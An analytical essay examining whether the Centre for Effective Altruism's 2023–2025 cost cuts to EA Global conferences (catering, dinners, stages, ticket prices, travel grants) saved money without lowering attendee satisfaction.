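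Much of the saving came from lower prices. CEA spent $1.7 million on the venue and catering for about 1,500 people in London in 2023, and $800,000 for about 1,400 people in 2024. Even if CEA had served two dinners in 2023 and none in 2024, at Boston's price of $65 per person, they would account for only about $195,000 of the $900,000 difference. In Boston, CEA returned to the same venue and spent over $260,000 less on food and drink, partly by serving less and partly by negotiating a lower price. It had also hired a production associate to do work it used to pay an outside company for.

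Savings from better negotiation are much easier to justify than savings from cutting dinners. If CEA gets the same room for half the price, attendees lose nothing and CEA doesn't need the 75 percent argument. Such savings also suggest that some of the earlier spending had bought very little, which fits CEA's later view that it had grown too fast to manage its costs well. Nathan had expected savings to come partly from worse locations, fewer suitable rooms and less daylight, so he may have been too pessimistic about how much attendees would have to give up.

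CEA recorded fewer talks because recording one stage cost about $50,000 and few people watched the videos. A commenter warned that attendees might go to more talks and hold fewer meetings if they couldn't watch the talks later. CEA had already considered this when it decided to cut recordings. It then removed a whole stage in Boston in 2024, saving about $55,000, and only a couple of people wrote in the feedback survey that there weren't enough talks. This mildly supports removing the stage, since attendees who strongly objected would probably have said so.

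In London, net cost per attendee fell to about $850 in 2025. Comparing this with the 2024 average of $1,300 exaggerates the improvement, because London was already cheaper than average. The 2024 London conference cost less than $1.5 million for about 1,400 people, or under $1,100 each before subtracting ticket income. Net cost per person therefore fell by at most a little over $200 between the two London conferences.

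Harling (2025), in *RobertHarling's quick takes*, called London 2025 one of CEA's most cost-effective conferences, based on net cost per attendee. In *A reflection on EA Global London*, he called it the most cost-effective in several years. Cost per attendee alone can't support either claim. The high LTR score makes it less likely that CEA saved money by holding a worse event, but it doesn't measure the conference's effect on careers.

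By 2025, attendance growth was probably lowering the cost per attendee more than spending cuts were. Li and colleagues report that all three EA Globals that year cost CEA less per attendee than in 2024. Attendance rose by 28 percent, while CEA's spending on the group of programmes that includes EA Global rose by 3 percent. If EA Global's own spending also rose by 3 percent, cost per attendee fell by about a fifth because more people shared it. Li and colleagues attribute much of the growth to moving the East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails, changes that had little to do with cuts such as serving fewer dinners.

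### What attendees paid instead

Between 2023 and 2024, net cost per attendee fell by about $600 but gross cost by only $400, so about a third of the saving for CEA's funders came from attendees paying more. Attendees contributed about $282,000 in 2023, or 4.7 percent of costs, and about $675,000 in 2024, or 16 percent. Charging attendees more may well be fair, since some of them can easily afford it and get a lot from the conference, but it doesn't make the conference cheaper for the movement as a whole.

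Going back to unpaid volunteers has a similar effect, since volunteers give up their time whether or not CEA pays them. CEA had paid the people who helped at its last two conferences of 2022. At the 2024 Bay Area conference, 47 of the 820 attendees volunteered, according to *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024* (2024).

Higher prices can also change who comes. Nathan expected the ticket price to rise from $200 to perhaps $500, with discounts for students and people on low incomes, and CEA's cost per ticket to fall from $1,500 to $1,000. A commenter thought $500 would be hard to justify for anyone who wasn't already deeply involved in the movement. If less involved people stayed away, the average LTR score could rise because the remaining attendees were more enthusiastic, even as the conference became less useful to people entering the field.

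The same problem makes it hard to judge the cuts to travel grants. Before 2023, CEA funded travel for people accepted to any of its conferences. In December 2022, it guessed that it would give out about 10 percent as much for future EA Globals. A commenter from Turkey had expected six people from a college group to attend the next EAGx in Europe, but thought that probably only one would go without travel funding. CEA could cut every travel grant without seeing its average satisfaction scores or connection counts fall, because the people who lost the most would stay home and never receive the survey.

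CEA has since tried to direct its travel money better. In the past, attendees used only about 70 to 75 percent of the travel support it approved, but for London in 2025 they used about 98 percent. CEA also changed its application process from 2023 so that one application covered all of that year's EA Globals, which let people book earlier. In 2022, several Australians who applied about 90 days before a conference heard back only 30 to 40 days before it. Another commenter found that a flight from London to San Francisco cost £400 to £500 two months ahead and could cost £1,500 or more at short notice. If booking earlier lowers a fare by £1,000, CEA or the attendee saves more than the cost of a dozen catered dinners without making the conference worse.

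### Whether the cuts were right

The figures since 2023 are good evidence that CEA could hold cheaper conferences without making attendees noticeably less happy. People did not stop recommending EA Global or meet far fewer people there, which would have been the worst outcome. CEA deserves credit for this, especially as it had predicted a slightly worse conference and scores went up.

They are much weaker evidence that each cut was right. CEA changed venues, food, talks, prices, staff and marketing over the same period, and the movement was recovering from the FTX scandal. If dinners had been worth more than they cost, the benefits of a better venue or a more cheerful community could have hidden the loss. CEA can't check this because it doesn't know what the same conferences would have been like with dinners and more travel grants.

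Paying suppliers lower prices was almost certainly right. Dropping the dinners and a stage was probably reasonable, because both were expensive and few people seem to have complained. The reduction in travel grants is the hardest to judge. It could matter more for AI safety than the cuts to food, because a promising student in a country with no AI safety employers may have few other ways to meet one.

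CEA's leaders were still uncertain about value for money in 2026. In their progress report, Zach and Oscar's best guess is that CEA as a whole became substantially more cost-effective in 2025, because participation in its programmes grew faster than its spending. They call for better evaluation, partly to measure the return on additional spending. CEA would have needed to know that return in 2023 to decide whether another $500 per attendee was worth it.

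As of October 2026, CEA doesn't appear to have published costs or scores for the 2026 San Francisco and London conferences. The London figures would be more useful because CEA planned to hold that conference at the same venue as in 2024 and 2025, the InterContinental hotel at the O2. If CEA also published the number of meals and travel grants for each year, it would be easier to tell whether changing them had made any difference.
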